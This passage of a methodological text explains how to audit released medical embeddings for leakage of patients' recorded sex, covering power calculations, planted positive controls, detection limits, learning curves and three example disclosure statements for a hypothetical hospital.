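$$n = \frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{2.487}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 7{,}700$$

The number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so it falls to about 1,900 per group for a score of 0.52 and 310 for 0.55. Testing ten auditors, each at a tenth of the error probability, raises the 7,700 to about 14,600.

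A small group limits what a test can detect, however large the other group is. In the chest-tube data, only 1,423 images show a tube. Even if every image came from a different patient and all were available for testing, the smallest score the test could detect with 80% power would be about 0.517.

This calculation covers a fixed auditor only, not how much better another auditor could do.

### Planting a signal

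A positive control is a test whose right answer is known. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one for a measurement on a language model. Before relying on the measurement, the researchers planted signals with true values of 4 and 2, and it returned 4.00 and 2.00.

In an audit, one can plant a signal without changing the representations:

1. Choose a yes-or-no pattern in Z that holds for half the people, such as "the first coordinate is above its median".
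2. Give each person an artificial label that agrees with the pattern with probability 0.55 and is otherwise random with respect to Z. The optimal auditor's balanced accuracy for this label is exactly 0.55, so the largest possible gap is 0.1.
3. Train and test the auditors on the artificial label exactly as for S.
4. Repeat with weaker and stronger signals, and with other patterns, such as distance from the centre.

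Even a simple signal can be hard to find. Suppose that Z has 512 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and that the auditor predicts the group whose average representation is closer. Because the averages are noisy, the direction the auditor learns differs from the true one by an angle θ, and the auditor's expected score is about 0.55 − 0.1 × θ/180°.

| Training people per group | Angle θ | Expected score |
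|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84° | 0.504 |
| 5,000 | 71° | 0.511 |
| 50,000 | 42° | 0.527 |
| 500,000 | 16° | 0.541 |

A score of 0.51 may therefore be a sign of a much stronger signal, which is a good reason to plan for detecting it.

Laboratories report a limit of detection, the weakest signal they can distinguish from background noise. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical data, defines it as the average reading from blank samples plus, typically, three standard deviations of the readings from a weak sample. In an audit, runs with random labels can serve as the blanks. With 2,500 people per group in the test set, the limit is about 0.50 + 3 × 0.007 = 0.521. In the example with 512 coordinates and 5,000 training people per group, the auditor reaches that score only if the optimal auditor would score about 0.57. An audit of this size could therefore easily miss a signal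 that allows a gap of 0.14.

Finding a planted signal shows only that the auditors can detect that kind of pattern at that strength. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the test missed a planted linear signal at strength 0.5 (p = 0.197) and detected it at strength 1 (p = 0.016). The paper states its result with this limit and makes no claim about weaker signals.

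### Curves of score against training size and capacity

The producer should also train each type of auditor at several sizes and on increasing numbers of people, then plot the scores on validation data so that the test set stays unused. If the score is still rising at the largest number of people, a recipient with labelled data from more people could probably predict the attribute better than the audit suggests.

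A flat curve shows that more data or a larger auditor of the same type made no visible difference over the range tested. The curve could still change beyond that range. Another type of auditor could also succeed where this one failed, as on the disc and ring, where logistic regression stays at chance however much data it has.

The curve may be rising too slowly to detect. In the table above, the expected score rises by only 0.007 as the training set grows from 500 to 5,000 people. That is about one standard error with 2,500 test people per group, so the curve would look flat at chance even though the optimal score is 0.55.

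Larger auditors can also score lower because they overfit. Logistic regression was the strongest auditor for 14 of the 41 versions of TEMPER that put the most weight on hiding the attribute. The size of the training set can also be misleading if the examples come from the wrong population, as in the ethnicity audit above.

### Three model statements

The hospital in these examples is hypothetical. If its auditor finds the attribute, it could write:

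> An auditor trained on 10,000 patients predicted recorded sex from the released embeddings of 4,000 other patients, 2,000 of each sex. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62 (95% interval 0.605 to 0.635; chance is 0.50). Another auditor may do better. Some classifier that uses these embeddings could have a demographic parity gap of at least 0.21. The hospital has not measured the gap for any classifier in use.

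This statement must include the score with its interval, the chance level, the number of people (not records) and the data the auditor learned from. The gap is calculated from the lower end of the interval, as 2 × 0.605 − 1 = 0.21. If the score is the highest of several, the chance level must come from a permutation test of the highest score.

If the auditors find nothing:

> The hospital trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and two neural networks on 10,000 patients and used validation patients to choose one. On 4,000 new patients, half of each sex, the chosen model's balanced accuracy for recorded sex was 0.502 (95% interval 0.487 to 0.517). In tests with artificial labels, the same procedure detected a linear signal with a best possible score of 0.57 in 17 of 20 runs, but a circular signal of the same strength in only 5. The audit does not rule out that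 another auditor or classifier could predict recorded sex more accurately.

Here the list of auditors, the training size and the positive controls are essential, because without them the reader can't tell what the audit could have found. The hospital shouldn't write that the embeddings "contain no information about sex". *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise warns that a negative result from a linear auditor of a language model is weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that such an auditor couldn't recover the property at the point examined.

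If the hospital releases only which of three cells each patient is in and uses FARE's procedure, it could write:

> With 95% confidence, no classifier that uses only the released cell has a demographic parity gap above 0.28 between patients recorded as male and female, and neither sex makes up more than 69% of any cell. The hospital fixed this encoder before testing it on independently sampled patients, and used 30,000 labelled patients in all. The limits assume accurate records and apply to the population from which the hospital drew these patients. They do not cover other attributes, later versions of the encoder, or recipients who have other information about a patient.

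The hospital should report a certified bound with its confidence level, the method used to derive it, every assumption and the population it covers. It should also identify the exact version of the encoder and state how many encoders it tried to certify, because the 95% confidence level applies to only one encoder unless the hospital corrected for the number it tried.
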